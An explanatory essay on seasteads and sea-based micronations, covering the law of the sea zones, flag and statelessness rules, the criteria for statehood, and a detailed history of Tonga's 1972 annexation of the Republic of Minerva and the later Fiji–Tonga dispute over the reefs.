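# Seasteads and sea-based micronations: how states ended their claims to autonomy, and what that predicts for offshore data centres

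## What is a seastead, and which state has power over it?

A seastead is a dwelling or settlement built to stay at sea, usually by people who want it to govern itself. Since the 1960s private groups have occupied old sea forts, piled sand on reefs and launched floating homes, hoping to live outside some or all state authority, and several of them have declared new countries. The Republic of Minerva appeared on a South Pacific reef in 1972. In 2017 and 2018 planners tried to get a floating island approved in French Polynesia, and in early 2019 a couple lived on a small platform off Phuket, Thailand. The only one of these projects still in place is Sealand, which has occupied a wartime gun platform off Suffolk, England, since 1967.

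A government's legal powers over such a project depend mostly on how far the structure is from the coast and on whether the law treats it as a ship or an artificial island. The same would be true of an offshore data centre whose owners declared it independent.

### Seasteads, micronations and what their founders want

Some seasteads are also micronations. In *Micronations*, the legal scholars Hobbs and Williams define a micronation as a self-declared nation that imitates the acts of a sovereign state (stamps, passports, a constitution) but has no basis in domestic or international law and is rarely recognised as a state by existing states. Hobbs and Williams count around 100 active micronations worldwide. Small states such as Monaco and San Marino are not micronations, because other states recognise them. The definition also excludes secession movements and Indigenous nations, because their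 claims have some historical basis.

By this definition, no micronation is a state. Hobbs and Williams accept this, and add that an entity which acquired a legal basis would stop being a micronation. The useful question is therefore whether anyone at sea could acquire one and become a state. Not every seasteader wants to. A family on a floating platform that is registered in an existing country, and who claim nothing more, have a seastead but not a micronation.

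People in the seasteading movement want different things, which are often confused. Some want full statehood. Others want only to escape a particular law, which doesn't require a country of their own. *Seasteading* (Friedman and Taylor, 2012) gives examples of this second aim: casino ships off the US coast before the Second World War, the pirate radio stations of the 1960s, and Women on Waves, a Dutch group that built a mobile clinic to offer abortions by ship, outside the territorial waters of countries that ban them. A third aim is a special zone in a host state's own waters, where that state agrees to lighter rules.

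The Seasteading Institute, the movement's main organisation, takes all of these positions in its FAQ. It promises "startup countries", asks supporters to help it get a maritime flag, and reports negotiations with governments over a "SeaZone", an economic zone where seasteading companies could build. A startup country needs other governments to recognise it as a state, whereas a flag or a SeaZone needs the agreement of only one government, which then keeps its authority over the seastead.

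### The case for voting with one's house

The Seasteading Institute was founded on 15 April 2008. According to its *The History of TSI*, the engineering idea came from Wayne Gramlich, who had read about an earlier scheme called the Oceania Project, thought its overheads were hopeless, and posted a smaller, more gradual plan on the web. Patri Friedman, a libertarian and a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, found the plan there. He had already looked into micronations and been disappointed by "an endless string of crackpots and failures". *Introducing The Seasteading Institute* (Friedman, 2008) announced that the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel had pledged $500,000 to start the organisation. The Thiel Foundation made its last donation in 2014.

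Friedman and Taylor make an economic argument for seasteads. They think of government as an industry, the largest in the world at about 30% of global output, with almost no new entrants and customers who find it very hard to leave. They think more competition would improve it. But the usual proposals, such as devolving power to regions or setting up charter cities, need the consent of existing governments, which would lose power by agreeing. Rewriting constitutions does not help either, because the same politicians write them. They conclude that reformers should stop working on rules and use technology to change the physical setting in which governments operate.

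On this view, a new government has to start at sea because states claim all the land and seldom sell any. Large objects are also cheap to move on water, so a household that dislikes its government can tow its home to a place with a different one; people can "vote with their houses". Bad government lowers the price of a house on land, and the owner takes the loss whether she stays or sells. A floating house keeps its value because its owner can move it to where the rules are better, which also makes her threat to leave credible.

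Friedman and Taylor expect the threat to leave to have only a minor effect when it comes from households, because jobs and friends tie people down far more than the cost of moving furniture does. They put more hope in businesses. Their best historical evidence is the Bajau Laut, a boat-dwelling people of Southeast Asia who until the 1950s lived in moorage communities of five to fifty families. The Bajau Laut needed a safe anchorage, fresh water, firewood and protection from slave raiders, so they allied with a coastal lord who provided these in return for preferential trade. Because there was always another lord a little further up the coast, lords had to offer decent terms, even to a people whom others on the coast despised. This is a good example of competition among rulers but a poor one of independence, because the Bajau Laut always had a lord. They look more like a seastead choosing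 a host state than one founding a new state.

Friedman and Taylor are more cautious about sovereignty than outsiders often assume. They treat independent, sovereign city-states on the high seas as a long-term goal, whereas Opinio Juris' *Seasteading* (2008), an early comment on an international-law blog, took them to be simply the goal. For the medium term, Friedman and Taylor want de facto autonomy, meaning that a community runs its own affairs in practice whatever its legal status. They expect no recognition and no seat at the United Nations for some time. They write that seasteads will have "little chance of survival" if the world's governments decide they do not like competition. They therefore advise seasteaders to respect national and international law and avoid trades that enrage coastal states. They rule out anonymous digital banking because it makes money laundering easy.

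This is a large concession, because seasteaders went to sea to avoid having to ask existing governments for anything, and their plan now depends on those governments choosing not to interfere.

### From the coast outward

How much tolerance a seastead needs from states depends first on its distance from the coast. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, or UNCLOS (United Nations, 1982), sets the rules. It has been in force since 16 November 1994 and has 172 parties. The United States is not a party, but some US courts have treated the convention as a statement of customary law (rules that bind states through general practice, without a treaty), according to the textbook chapter *Maritime Transit and the High Seas*.

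States measure their zones in nautical miles (nm), each 1.852 km, from a baseline. The baseline is normally the low-water line along the coast, as marked on official charts (United Nations, 1982). Under article 11 of the same text, offshore installations and artificial islands do not count as harbour works, so they cannot move the baseline outward.

The territorial sea extends up to 12 nm (22 km) from the baseline. The coastal state is sovereign there, much as it is on land (Galea 2009, *Artificial Islands in The Law of the Sea*). Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage", but their passage must be continuous and expeditious. They may stop or anchor only as part of ordinary navigation, in distress, or to help others in distress. A seastead that stays in place is not in passage, so in the territorial sea it is subject to the coastal state's law, or to whatever exemption that state grants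 it.

The contiguous zone comes next and extends up to 24 nm. Under article 33, in the official British text published by the foreign ministry (FCDO, 1999), the coastal state may exercise the control in this zone that it needs to prevent breaches of its customs, tax, immigration and health laws within its territory or territorial sea, and to punish breaches that took place there. For example, a patrol boat may stop a smuggler entering or leaving. Article 33 alone would not let the state tax a business merely for operating 15 nm offshore.

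That gap matters little in practice, because the exclusive economic zone (EEZ) usually covers the same water. The EEZ starts where the territorial sea ends and runs to 200 nm (370 km) from the baseline. The coastal state has only the powers there that the treaty lists, not sovereignty. Article 56 gives the state rights over living and non-living natural resources and over other economic uses of the zone, such as drawing energy from water, currents and winds. It also gives the state jurisdiction over marine research, environmental protection, and the establishment and use of artificial islands, installations and structures.

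Article 60 spells out the power over structures, and it is the most important article for seasteads. The coastal state alone may build, or authorise and regulate, three classes of thing in its EEZ:

- artificial islands of any kind;
- installations and structures that serve the purposes in article 56 or any other economic purpose;
- installations and structures that may interfere with the coastal state's rights in the zone.

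The coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over all of these structures, including over customs, tax, health, safety and immigration law. It may also declare safety zones around them, normally no wider than 500 metres, which all ships must respect. The structures have no territorial sea of their own.

The wording leaves a small gap because the list omits installations that have no economic purpose and interfere with nothing. Oude Elferink (2013), in *Artificial Islands, Installations and Structures*, attributes the omission mostly to naval powers' wish to place military devices in other countries' zones; housing was not a factor. The phrase "may interfere" also gives the coastal state some discretion. The question of whether a small private dwelling falls within the gap arose in practice off Phuket.

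A coastal state's sovereignty ends 12 miles from shore, but a state that has claimed an EEZ also controls building throughout that zone, which can extend to 200 nm. Most coastal states have claimed one. Sun (2025), in *Competing Uses of the Exclusive Economic Zone*, counts more than 110 of 151 that claim the full 200 nm. The Seasteading Institute describes a seastead "in international waters 12 miles from the coast", a 20-minute ferry ride from shore. At that ferry's speed, a site just beyond 200 nm would be about five and a half hours out. Many of the businesses that seasteaders propose, from cheap surgery for visiting patients to an office ship for foreign founders near Silicon Valley, only make sense close to their customers, so they would lose the location they need if they moved far enough out to escape article 60.

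The high seas lie beyond every EEZ. Article 87 opens them to all states and gives states the freedom to build artificial islands that international law permits, with due regard for other states' interests. This freedom, which seasteaders like to cite, belongs to states, so a private builder would have to rely on one. Even here, a coastal state may have jurisdiction over a structure standing on the seabed, since a continental shelf can extend past 200 nm and, as Oude Elferink points out, article 80 applies the rules of article 60 to structures on the shelf.

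Under article 89, no state may validly claim sovereignty over any part of the high seas. Defenders of seasteading can correctly answer that the article binds only states, so a private group may break no rule by being there. But if the group became a state, it could not validly claim the water around it. It might try to claim only its own deck, which would avoid the wording of article 89 but leave open whether a deck can be a country's territory. Moving closer to land, into the EEZ, would not avoid the article, because article 58 applies articles 88 to 115 there wherever they are compatible with the EEZ rules.

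### Ship or artificial island?

Which state has power over a floating structure can depend on whether it is legally a ship or an artificial island. In a foreign EEZ, a ship has freedom of navigation and is mainly under the jurisdiction of the state where it is registered, its flag state. An artificial island in the same spot is under the exclusive jurisdiction of the coastal state.

UNCLOS does not define "artificial island" or "installation or structure". Drawing on the treaty's definition of a natural island, Oude Elferink defines an artificial island as land above water at high tide that people have made by piling material on the seabed. A steel tower or a moored platform would then be an installation or structure. The classification of mobile craft, such as floating oil-production units, may depend on whether the unit has its own engines, how it operates, and which activity the rule in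 question is meant to regulate. Galea defines artificial islands much more broadly, including structures fixed to the seabed only temporarily and even mobile ones. Sun records that treaties under the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, count floating platforms as ships, with exceptions for platforms at work on the seabed. A single barge could therefore be a ship under a pollution treaty and an installation under article 60 of UNCLOS.

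The Seasteading Institute says that seasteads are not artificial islands, because artificial islands don't float. On Oude Elferink's reading, the distinction matters legally because Article 60 covers every artificial island, whatever its purpose, but only those installations that have an economic purpose or may interfere with the coastal state's rights. A floating business would still be covered, because its purpose is economic.

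A seastead might claim to be a ship. Louis McDonough Monroy, a researcher in maritime law at Ghent University, thinks that a barge might arguably qualify if it can navigate, alone or with help from other vessels. But Sun describes freedom of navigation as unrestricted transit through the zone between two destinations, with related uses such as refuelling at sea. A vessel moored in one place for years, with people living and trading on it, fits that description badly. A coastal state would have a fair argument that it had become an installation, even if its papers described it as a ship.

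Mobility also has legal limits, so a seastead that wants to escape a state's rules by moving is safer leaving before a dispute begins. If a vessel breaks the coastal state's EEZ rules and flees, article 111 lets that state's ships chase it onto the high seas, provided the chase begins inside the zone, after a signal to stop, and continues without a break. The right ends when the vessel reaches the territorial sea of its own state or a third state.

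### What a flag gives, and what it costs

If a vessel does count as a ship, its flag largely determines which state has power over it. Under article 91, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and there must be a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, a term the treaty does not define. Under article 92, a ship sails under one flag only and, on the high seas, is subject to that state's exclusive jurisdiction, with a few exceptions. In practice, other governments generally have to go through the flag state before they interfere with the ship.

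Exclusive jurisdiction also means that the flag state's law applies on board. Article 94 requires that state to control its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. It must keep a register, have qualified surveyors inspect each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards, and ensure that each ship has competent officers and a suitable crew. A seastead that registers with a flag state therefore accepts that state's law and inspections and gives up any claim to be a country.

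Supporters of seasteading have looked for the least demanding version of this bargain. The Seasteading Institute published a study of flagging options that examined six likely host countries, all with open registries, which sell "flags of convenience" to foreign owners. *Seasteads Compliant with International Maritime Conventions* (2020), by a law professor who advises the Institute, examined which shipping treaties would apply to a seastead. It found that most do not apply if the seastead stays fixed in place, measures less than 24 metres at the waterline and never enters a foreign port. Smaller craft in sheltered water are exempt from even more rules, with thresholds at 12 metres, 400 gross tonnage and 15 people.

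A house could stay within those limits, but a town or a large data centre would exceed them. Following the advice to stay fixed in place spares the owner from rules written for voyaging ships, but it makes the structure look more like an installation that the coastal state controls under article 60. It also gives up the ability to sail away, which the economic theory depends on.

### Without a flag

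A seastead might fly no flag, or one of its own design that no state accepts. The Seasteading Institute warns its followers that a seastead without a flag has the status of floating debris or, worse, of a suspect vessel that can be inspected and seized.

Under the treaty, a warship normally may not board a foreign ship on the high seas. Article 110 makes an exception where there is reasonable ground for suspecting that the ship is engaged in piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting (with some conditions), or that it has no nationality. The warship may first send a boat under an officer to check the ship's right to its flag. If suspicion remains after the officer has seen the documents, the warship may carry out a further examination on board, with all possible consideration. If the suspicion was groundless and the ship did nothing to justify it, the ship is owed compensation. If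 a ship uses two flags according to convenience, article 92 allows other states to treat it as having no nationality.

Legal commentators go further than the treaty text on what a boarding state may do once it has established that a ship is stateless. McDonough Monroy describes universal jurisdiction, under which all states may be allowed to enforce their laws on board. *Sea-Based Nations and Sovereignty*, from the maritime-security think tank CIMSEC, concludes from US statutes and case law, and some international law, that an unflagged vessel has no protection against any state that wants to exercise jurisdiction over it. It puts vessels under the flag of an unrecognised nation in the same position. Maritimes Crimes' *How stateless vessels challenge maritime order under UNCLOS?* (2026) gives two options: seizing the ship, or letting it sail on and warning the authorities at its next port,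 which makes sense when the boarding state has no real interest in the vessel.

Article 110 permits only examination. For pirates, article 105 lets any state seize the ship, arrest those on board and have its courts decide the penalties, and article 109 provides powers of arrest and seizure for unauthorised broadcasting. No article provides similar powers over a ship merely because it has no nationality. The text therefore supports a respectable argument that the boarding state needs some further ground before it prosecutes anyone. But a stateless ship has no flag state to make that argument, or to protest and claim damages as Panama could if a navy mistreated a Panamanian ship. The only governments that might have standing are the home governments of the people on board, and the founders may well have been trying to get away from them.

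The position of a stateless platform that is not a ship is even less clear. Article 110 covers only ships. McDonough Monroy notes that UNCLOS has provisions for ships without a nationality but none for an artificial island on the high seas outside the jurisdiction of the state that built or deployed it. He concludes that such a platform would either come under the jurisdiction of the state from which its owners operate or register it, or be stateless. That seems likely, but it is an inference, because no rule states it.

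### Why four criteria have not produced a state

The remaining way out is to become the state oneself. Founders of micronations usually appeal to the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which Hobbs and Williams describe as the most commonly adopted definition of a state. It has four criteria:

1. a defined territory;
2. a permanent population;
3. a government;
4. the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

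The criteria for statehood look easy to meet. Even a very small territory can be a state, as Vatican City is with 0.17 square miles and about 800 people. States also keep their status if they later fall short of the criteria, as Somalia did through years without an effective government. A platform with a few dozen residents and an elected council might therefore seem to qualify.

Hobbs and Williams think that micronations still fail to qualify as states, because they follow the jurist James Crawford in treating the core of statehood as governing power over territory to the exclusion of others. A micronation that survives only because its neighbour does not think it worth acting against has not excluded that neighbour. They accept that a group might create a state if it lawfully held an area outside every state's authority and built a government that really controlled it. Whether it had done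 so would be a question of fact and, under article 3 of the Montevideo Convention, would not depend on recognition by other states.

McDonough Monroy is more sceptical about the high seas in particular. He argues that state practice is overwhelmingly against such claims, and gives Sealand as the example of an offshore claimant that no state recognises. He traces this reluctance to the principle behind article 89, that these waters are common to all. The two positions are closer than they sound, because his concerns what governments will accept, while the other concerns what could count as a state in principle.

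For anyone living on a platform, the second matters more. Recognition is a decision that each government takes for itself, and the four criteria do not oblige it to say yes. During the First World War France recognised Poland and Czechoslovakia, which had no territory at the time. Somaliland declared its independence from Somalia in 1991 and arguably met the criteria, yet when Hobbs and Williams wrote, no state had recognised it. Governments have little reason to encourage people to secede from them, and international law does not generally treat one-sided secession outside the colonial setting as lawful. CIMSEC puts the practical requirement well: the new nation needs either broad recognition or a champion strong enough to make others leave it alone. A seastead with such a champion would have little need of the Montevideo criteria. Without one, it has the status that its location and its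 construction give it:

| Zone | Structure | State in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea (0–12 nm) | Artificial island or platform | Coastal state, as sovereign |
| Territorial sea (0–12 nm) | Foreign ship | Flag state, subject to the coastal state's laws; passage only, no settling |
| EEZ (12–200 nm), including the contiguous zone (12–24 nm) | Artificial island, or platform that is economic or may interfere with the coastal state's rights | Coastal state, exclusively |
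| EEZ (12–200 nm) | Flagged ship in transit | Flag state; coastal state for resources and the environment, and for customs, tax, immigration and health checks out to 24 nm |
| High seas | Artificial island or platform | The state that builds or deploys it, by inference; coastal state if it stands on that state's continental shelf |
| High seas | Flagged ship | Flag state |
| EEZ or high seas | Ship without a flag | No flag state; any state's warship may board, and lawyers disagree about what it may do next |

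## How did Tonga take over the Republic of Minerva?

The Kingdom of Tonga annexed the territory of the Republic of Minerva in June 1972, when the republic had existed for five months, almost entirely on paper. Much of the law in the previous section did not exist yet. UNCLOS was ten years away, and neither Tonga nor Fiji had an exclusive economic zone. Tonga therefore could not forbid building on a reef some 165 nm from its nearest island, as a coastal state could today under article 60. It had to claim the reef as territory, and to do that it built its own islands.

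### Oliver's search for an unclaimed place

Michael Oliver, the republic's founder, was a property developer and coin dealer in Nevada. The historian Craib (2022), in *The Brief Life and Watery Death of a ’70s Libertarian Micronation*, places him among Americans who wanted to leave the United States in the 1960s and 1970s for private territories run largely by contract. Many of them expected the currency to collapse or the population to outgrow its resources. Craib gives as much weight to Oliver's fear of social unrest and totalitarianism. Two earlier attempts had failed without any government having to act. Leicester Hemingway, Ernest Hemingway's younger brother, declared a Republic of New Atlantis on a bamboo raft off Jamaica in 1964, and a hurricane soon sank it. The engineer Werner Stiefel and his recruits built a ship in New York State, sailed it to the Bahamas and lost it there in heavy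 weather.

In 1968 Oliver published *A New Constitution for a New Country*. According to a popular retelling, History News Network's *The Libertarian Dream Was Tried Here*, his proposed country would outlaw only acts that infringed someone else's rights. It would fund itself with fees from offshore banks and let companies base their headquarters there without regulation or tax. Oliver gathered about 2,000 investors and set up the Ocean Life Research Foundation. Kimura (1982), a law-review study of sea boundaries in the South Pacific, records that the Foundation claimed 200,000 members in several countries. Nothing the Foundation did afterwards suggests it had resources on that scale.

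Oliver first looked for a government that would sell him an island and sovereignty over it, but found none. The Foundation then searched for "any place in the world that was unclaimed", as its president later put it. Oliver also hoped for corporate tenants. In 1972 Carl Gerstacker, the chairman of Dow Chemical, said in a speech that he had long dreamed of moving the company's headquarters to an island that no nation owned. Oliver offered him Minerva, but Gerstacker did not respond.

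### A claim to land under water

The Minerva Reefs are two coral formations 18 miles apart, southwest of Tonga and southeast of Fiji. Parts of both are above water at low tide. Before anyone built on them, high tide covered the southern reef with more than three feet of water and the northern reef with even more.

Sailors knew the reefs mainly for shipwrecks. In 1962 the Tongan captain Tevita Fifita ran a cutter onto the southern reef, and he and his crew were marooned there for 102 days. Kimura reports that Fifita went back in 1966, raised the Tongan flag and proclaimed the reefs annexed to Tonga. Tonga therefore had more of a claim to the reefs than the Foundation believed, although a captain's proclamation is much weaker evidence of title than an act of government.

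On 16 January 1972 two members of the Foundation set sail for the reefs with three crew. They piled coral rock into a mound ten feet high on each reef, planted poles with reflectors and beacon lights, and raised a flag with a yellow torch on a blue field. The writer John Snare, quoted in *30 years ago*, a column of old magazine extracts, dated the claim to 19 January, which fits a departure on the 16th. History News Network has the party leaving for Fiji in January 1971, which appears to be a year too early. Waqanivala, in *The Spirit of Minerva*, a study of the later border dispute, puts the Foundation's first arrival in August 1971, so there may have been an earlier trip.

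The founders tried to use the mounds as evidence of title. An Auckland law firm sent New Zealand's naval authorities a detailed notice of where the markers stood, describing it as both a matter of navigational safety and proof of "valid occupation". The Foundation then wrote to more than 100 governments, including the US government, to declare Minervan sovereignty and ask for recognition.

No actual state ever recognised Minerva. The one favourable reply came from the Sultanate of Occussi-Ambeno, a country supposedly on the island of Timor that Bruce Grenville, a New Zealand anarchist, had invented.

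Oliver appointed Morris "Bud" Davis, a former project engineer at the aerospace company North American Rockwell, as provisional president. Davis ran the republic from his living room in California and, according to Kimura, had never seen the reefs. In April, the republic still had no residents and not enough dry land for people to live on. The Press' *Reefs study complete* (1972) reported from New Zealand that consulting engineers had finished a feasibility study, that the group planned to reclaim at least 13 acres, and that cyclones had delayed the dredges due to start work that month.

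### Tonga builds its own islands

In February 1972 the South Pacific Forum, a regional group of governments, met in Canberra, and Australia, New Zealand, Nauru, the Cook Islands, Western Samoa and Fiji agreed to join Tonga in opposing the Foundation's claim. Fiji's prime minister, Ratu Sir Kamisese Mara, called the precedent "rather dangerous" and asked what would stop such people from doing the same in Fiji. That month Tongan officials also put a refuge station on each reef. Each station was a box with a beacon and a survival kit, marked "Maintained by the Government of Tonga".

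Sanft's *Tongan King's secret midnight mission*, a news agency dispatch sent from the Tongan capital on 30 June 1972, gives the best account of what followed. About a month earlier, King Taufa'ahau Tupou IV had sailed in the middle of the night to inspect the reef with his minister of police and his director of works. He meant to keep the trip secret, but the news leaked and he had to announce his intentions. Three days later he sent men and materials to build two concrete islands. The government had taken legal advice and believed that a state could claim only land that stood above high water.

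About 100 men, most of them prisoners, worked under the minister of police to build a platform on each reef, with a steel mast in the middle. One prisoner died in an incident for which a fellow prisoner was awaiting trial when Sanft wrote.

The king timed the work so that he could announce the claim when he opened parliament on 15 June. The Tonga Government Gazette published the *Proclamation* (1972) in an extraordinary issue that day. The king claimed the reefs because Tongans had long fished there and regarded them as part of the kingdom, and because Tonga had "now created" two islands on them, Teleki Tokelau in the north and Teleki Tonga in the south. He proclaimed that these islands, and all islands, rocks, reefs, foreshores and waters within twelve miles of them, were part of Tonga. Parliament passed an enabling act as its first business later that day.

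The word "affirm" helped Tonga because it implied that the reefs had always been Tongan, whereas a new claim in June would have come five months after the Foundation's. But in 1887 an earlier king had declared the kingdom's borders as a rectangle of ocean with its western edge at 177° west, and the reefs lie near 179° west. Davis himself pointed out that the reefs were about 100 miles outside these borders. The king replied that they should have become Tongan long before, because they had belonged to an early chief whose other lands had all passed to the kingdom. A Tongan minister later told Kimura that this claim rested on oral tradition.

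Davis arrived in Nuku'alofa as the king was making the announcement. He stayed two days but failed to get an audience, so he argued his case to reporters. He said that the republic had existed first and that its reefs belonged to Caribbean Pacific Enterprises, a company incorporated in Nevada. This was a strange argument for the president of a sovereign state, because it made his country's title depend on another country's company law.

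Davis had brought the feasibility study and a film about a planned sea city. The study recommended concrete platforms on piers at a provisional cost of $65,000 an acre, so 13 acres would have cost about $845,000. The Foundation imagined a city of up to 30,000 people (Kimura gives 250,000), and Davis promised years of work for every unemployed man in Tonga. Officials invited him to put his proposals in writing.

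The king left for the reefs at midnight on 24 June, again in secret, with members of the new legislature and about 100 guests. They raised the Tongan flag over both platforms on 26 June. The king told Sanft that he wanted to stop any foreign power from "sitting on our front door". Sanft noted that the annexation also enlarged the waters in which Tonga could fish and look for oil. Later that year Tonga began running a patrol boat to keep foreign fishing vessels away.

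The Forum met again in September, in Suva, Fiji. Its members recognised Tonga's historical association with the reefs and agreed that they could not accept any other claim to sovereignty over them. But they did not say that Tonga owned the reefs, which became important once Fiji wanted them for itself.

Davis called the annexation an invasion, according to a newspaper report listed in Kook Science's *Republic of Minerva*. By most accounts Oliver later dismissed him, though probably not before the end of 1972, since on 25 November The Press still described Davis as the self-proclaimed president and reported that he planned to visit his country in 1973. One 35-dollar Minervan coin is dated 1973, after the republic had lost its territory. Oliver went on to back secession movements on two existing islands, Abaco in the Bahamas and Espiritu Santo in what is now Vanuatu, but both movements failed.

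### The convict army and the brass band

Popular histories present Tonga's takeover of Minerva as a comic story. Craib opens his essay by telling the familiar version as a fairy tale. In it, the king empties the kingdom's only jail to raise a small army, boards the royal yacht with the convicts and a four-piece brass band, pulls down Minerva's flag and destroys the platform. History News Network puts the number of convicts at five and dates the landing to 21 June. It adds that one convict died in a fight after the ceremony and was buried on the reef.

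Prisoners did go to the reef, but as builders. Sanft reports that about 100 men, not five, worked on the site and that they had finished before the flag-raising. The gazette supports this order of events, because on 15 June the king was already describing islands that Tonga had created. So does The Press' *Royal amnesty* (1972), which reported in September that the king had pardoned thirteen prisoners who had worked on the reef project before the annexation. One of the founders, quoted in *30 years ago*, also remembered that the king came "with a group of prisoners" who built something and left.

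Other details of the story also need correcting. The prisoner died during the construction work, and the Tongans took his body home for burial. The king's ship was an inter-island ferry, the *Olovaha*. He also seems to have had little reason to destroy a platform, since Tonga's legal theory called for more dry surface on the reef. Kimura writes that the Tongans added to the Foundation's mounds and lowered its flag. Sanft does not mention the flag being lowered.

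The evidence for the brass band is better than one might expect. Waqanivala lists it among the king's party on the *Olovaha*, along with members of the defence force and reporters. Her source is a later account of the ship's role, and a relative of a Tongan official who was on the voyage confirmed it to her. The legend seems to combine two trips, one by a prison work gang with concrete and another by the king with legislators and musicians.

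Minerva is a precedent for a planned legal takeover rather than a whimsical raid. Tonga's government took legal advice, built what it thought the law required, passed an act of parliament and had secured its neighbours' support four months earlier.

### Was Tonga's claim any better in law?

Tonga's legal advice was out of date. In 1930 a League of Nations conference had defined an island as an area of land permanently above the high-water mark. Its commentary expressly included artificial islands, provided they were true portions of territory and not floating works or anchored buoys. A solid platform above the tide had a good chance of qualifying as an island under that definition.

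The question came up again in 1954 at the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts treaties. J.P.A. François, who was preparing the rules on the territorial sea, thought other states could object when a state built an artificial island outside its own waters, and could refuse to recognise it. If none objected, the island would get a territorial sea. He would have accepted an island of heaped sand or rubble, but not a lighthouse or technical installation. The British jurist Hersch Lauterpacht wanted to limit the definition of an island to natural land, so that nobody could extend a country's waters by building. The Commission rejected his amendment by five votes to four.

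Lauterpacht's view prevailed four years later, when article 10 of the 1958 Convention on the Territorial Sea defined an island as "naturally-formed" land that stays dry at high tide. Tonga was a party to that convention. Its platforms stood above high tide but were not naturally formed.

American judges had already used a definition like this against would-be countries. *Republics of the Reefs* (Menefee, 1994) describes two rival groups that tried to found the Grand Capri Republic and Atlantis, Isle of Gold, on coral reefs off Florida. Both groups argued that the reefs were islands and so open to colonisation. In 1969 a federal court found that the reefs were completely submerged at mean high tide and therefore not islands. It treated them as part of the US continental shelf, where nobody could build without a permit. Minerva was much farther from any coast, and the king's proclamation did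 not mention a continental shelf.

Kimura concludes that the Minerva Reefs are probably "low-tide elevations", natural features that the sea covers at high tide. A low-tide elevation can extend a state's territorial sea only if it lies within twelve miles of that state's other territory. The nearest Tongan island, Ata, is about 170 miles away. On this reading, Tonga had no right to the twelve-mile belt it proclaimed.

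Article 10 determines which features have a territorial sea, but it does not determine who owns the reefs themselves or a concrete platform. Tonga also had a problem claiming ownership, because if the reefs were not islands and lay in no state's waters, they were part of the high seas, which the 1958 treaties already prohibited any state from claiming.

Tonga defended its claim on two grounds. The first was historical, since its people had used the reefs for generations and other governments accepted the connection. The second was that the reefs had real islands. At a UN conference in 1974, a Tongan delegate, Prince Tupouto'a, accepted that an artificial structure has no territorial sea, but said that this had by no means settled the question of islands. His argument is hard to reconcile with the king's own proclamation, which said that Tonga had created the islands. François's old test would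 have helped Tonga more, since no government objected in 1972, but the 1958 convention had dropped it.

A contributor to Flags of the World recalled in 2001 that the founders had first asked the king whether he claimed the reef, and that he did not. If true, this would damage the historical argument, but nothing in the 1972 reports supports it. The refuge stations also show that Tonga was asserting an interest within weeks of the Foundation's landing.

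The Foundation's case was weaker than Tonga's. Its coral mounds were no more natural than Tonga's concrete. As a private group, it could not rely on the rules that let states acquire territory, and Minerva had no inhabitants, so it failed the most basic test of statehood. The Foundation's best argument, that it claimed the reefs first, mattered only if the law allowed anyone to own them. In that case, Tonga could point to the fishing and perhaps to Captain Fifita's flag. *The People's Almanac* (1978), quoted by Flags of the World, describes Minerva as more authentic than most micronations because it "actually has some land", though it notes that the land disappears at high tide.

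### Neighbours, settlers and the attempt of 1982

The law shaped how Tonga took the reefs, but it does not explain why the annexation lasted. A court applying the 1958 rules might well have rejected both claims, but neither side brought a case. Davis told reporters that the Foundation did not want an "ownership squabble" at the United Nations.

One of the founders said that they "didn't have anyone at the Reef at that instant". This made the takeover easy for Tonga, because the king did not have to arrest or evict anyone, and no government had a mistreated citizen to complain about. If the dredges had arrived in April, he might have found some American settlers on a few acres of sand and faced a harder decision.

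In 1982 a group of Americans, again led by Davis, occupied the reefs. Tongan troops forced them off after three weeks, according to The Fiji Times' *Fact File*. This is some evidence of how Tonga would have responded to settlers at the time of the takeover, though it is thin, and the comparison is imperfect because Tonga had held the reefs for ten years by 1982. Still, it suggests that settlers would more likely have delayed the takeover than prevented it.

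The neighbours' support probably mattered more than either the law or the lack of settlers. The Foundation's expedition had chartered its boat and bought its building materials in Fiji, and its engineers and lawyers were in Auckland. A colony on the reef would have needed food, fuel and fresh water shipped from the same places, and from February 1972 the governments of both Fiji and New Zealand opposed it. Either government could have made life on the reef impossible by blocking these supplies, without sending a ship there.

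Tonga's legal position was weak, but the Forum's backing also removed the main risk, that another state would challenge it. History News Network claims that Australia went further and pressed Tonga to act. That is possible, but the king gave his own reasons, and Tonga needed little persuading to claim an area its people already fished.

The founders' home governments might have changed the outcome, but as far as Kimura could find, no government ever recognised the republic or opposed Tonga's claim in the decade that followed. Tonga's claim might not have survived a lawsuit, but it was safe as long as no state wanted to bring one.

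### Fiji changes its mind

In 1972 the reefs gave Tonga at most a little over 3,000 square kilometres of water, in two overlapping circles. The exclusive economic zone made the reefs far more valuable. Kimura reports that if each reef had a 200-mile zone, Tonga's waters would overlap with Fiji's by more than 18,500 square nautical miles (about 63,000 square kilometres) and with New Zealand's, around the Kermadec Islands, by another 5,000 square nautical miles. By 1977 Fiji's foreign minister was saying that Fiji and Tonga would have to settle the reefs' status between themselves.

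The dispute became open in 2005, when Fiji complained to the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining, and denounced the 1972 proclamation. Tonga filed a counterclaim, and the news site Kaniva Tonga reports that the authority reached no conclusion. According to Pacific Policy's *Pushing the boundaries* (2014), Tonga took offence because it believed Fiji had accepted the proclamation in 1972 and again at the Forum that September. But the Forum had only ruled out other claims and affirmed Tonga's historical connection to the reefs. Fiji could accept that to keep a group of Americans off the reef and still deny having conceded Tongan ownership. Fiji has since argued that the reefs lie inside its own maritime zone. Waqanivala reports that New Zealand scientists measured the reefs as 11.5 nautical miles on the Fijian side of the line midway between the two countries.

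Fiji and Tonga have both sent ships to the reefs. Fijian patrol boats chased yachts away in 2009. Fijian sailors later destroyed Tonga's navigation beacons, which Kaniva Tonga dates to 2010 and Waqanivala to May 2011. Conan, in *South China Sea Ruling Could Affect Atoll with Strange History*, counts two such incidents, the latest in 2011, and says that the Fijians withdrew when Tongan ships arrived. Waqanivala links the 2011 incident to the escape of Roko Ului Mara, a Fijian officer wanted for sedition, whom a Tongan naval vessel picked up at the reef that May. Mara was the youngest son of the Fijian prime minister who had warned of a dangerous precedent in 1972.

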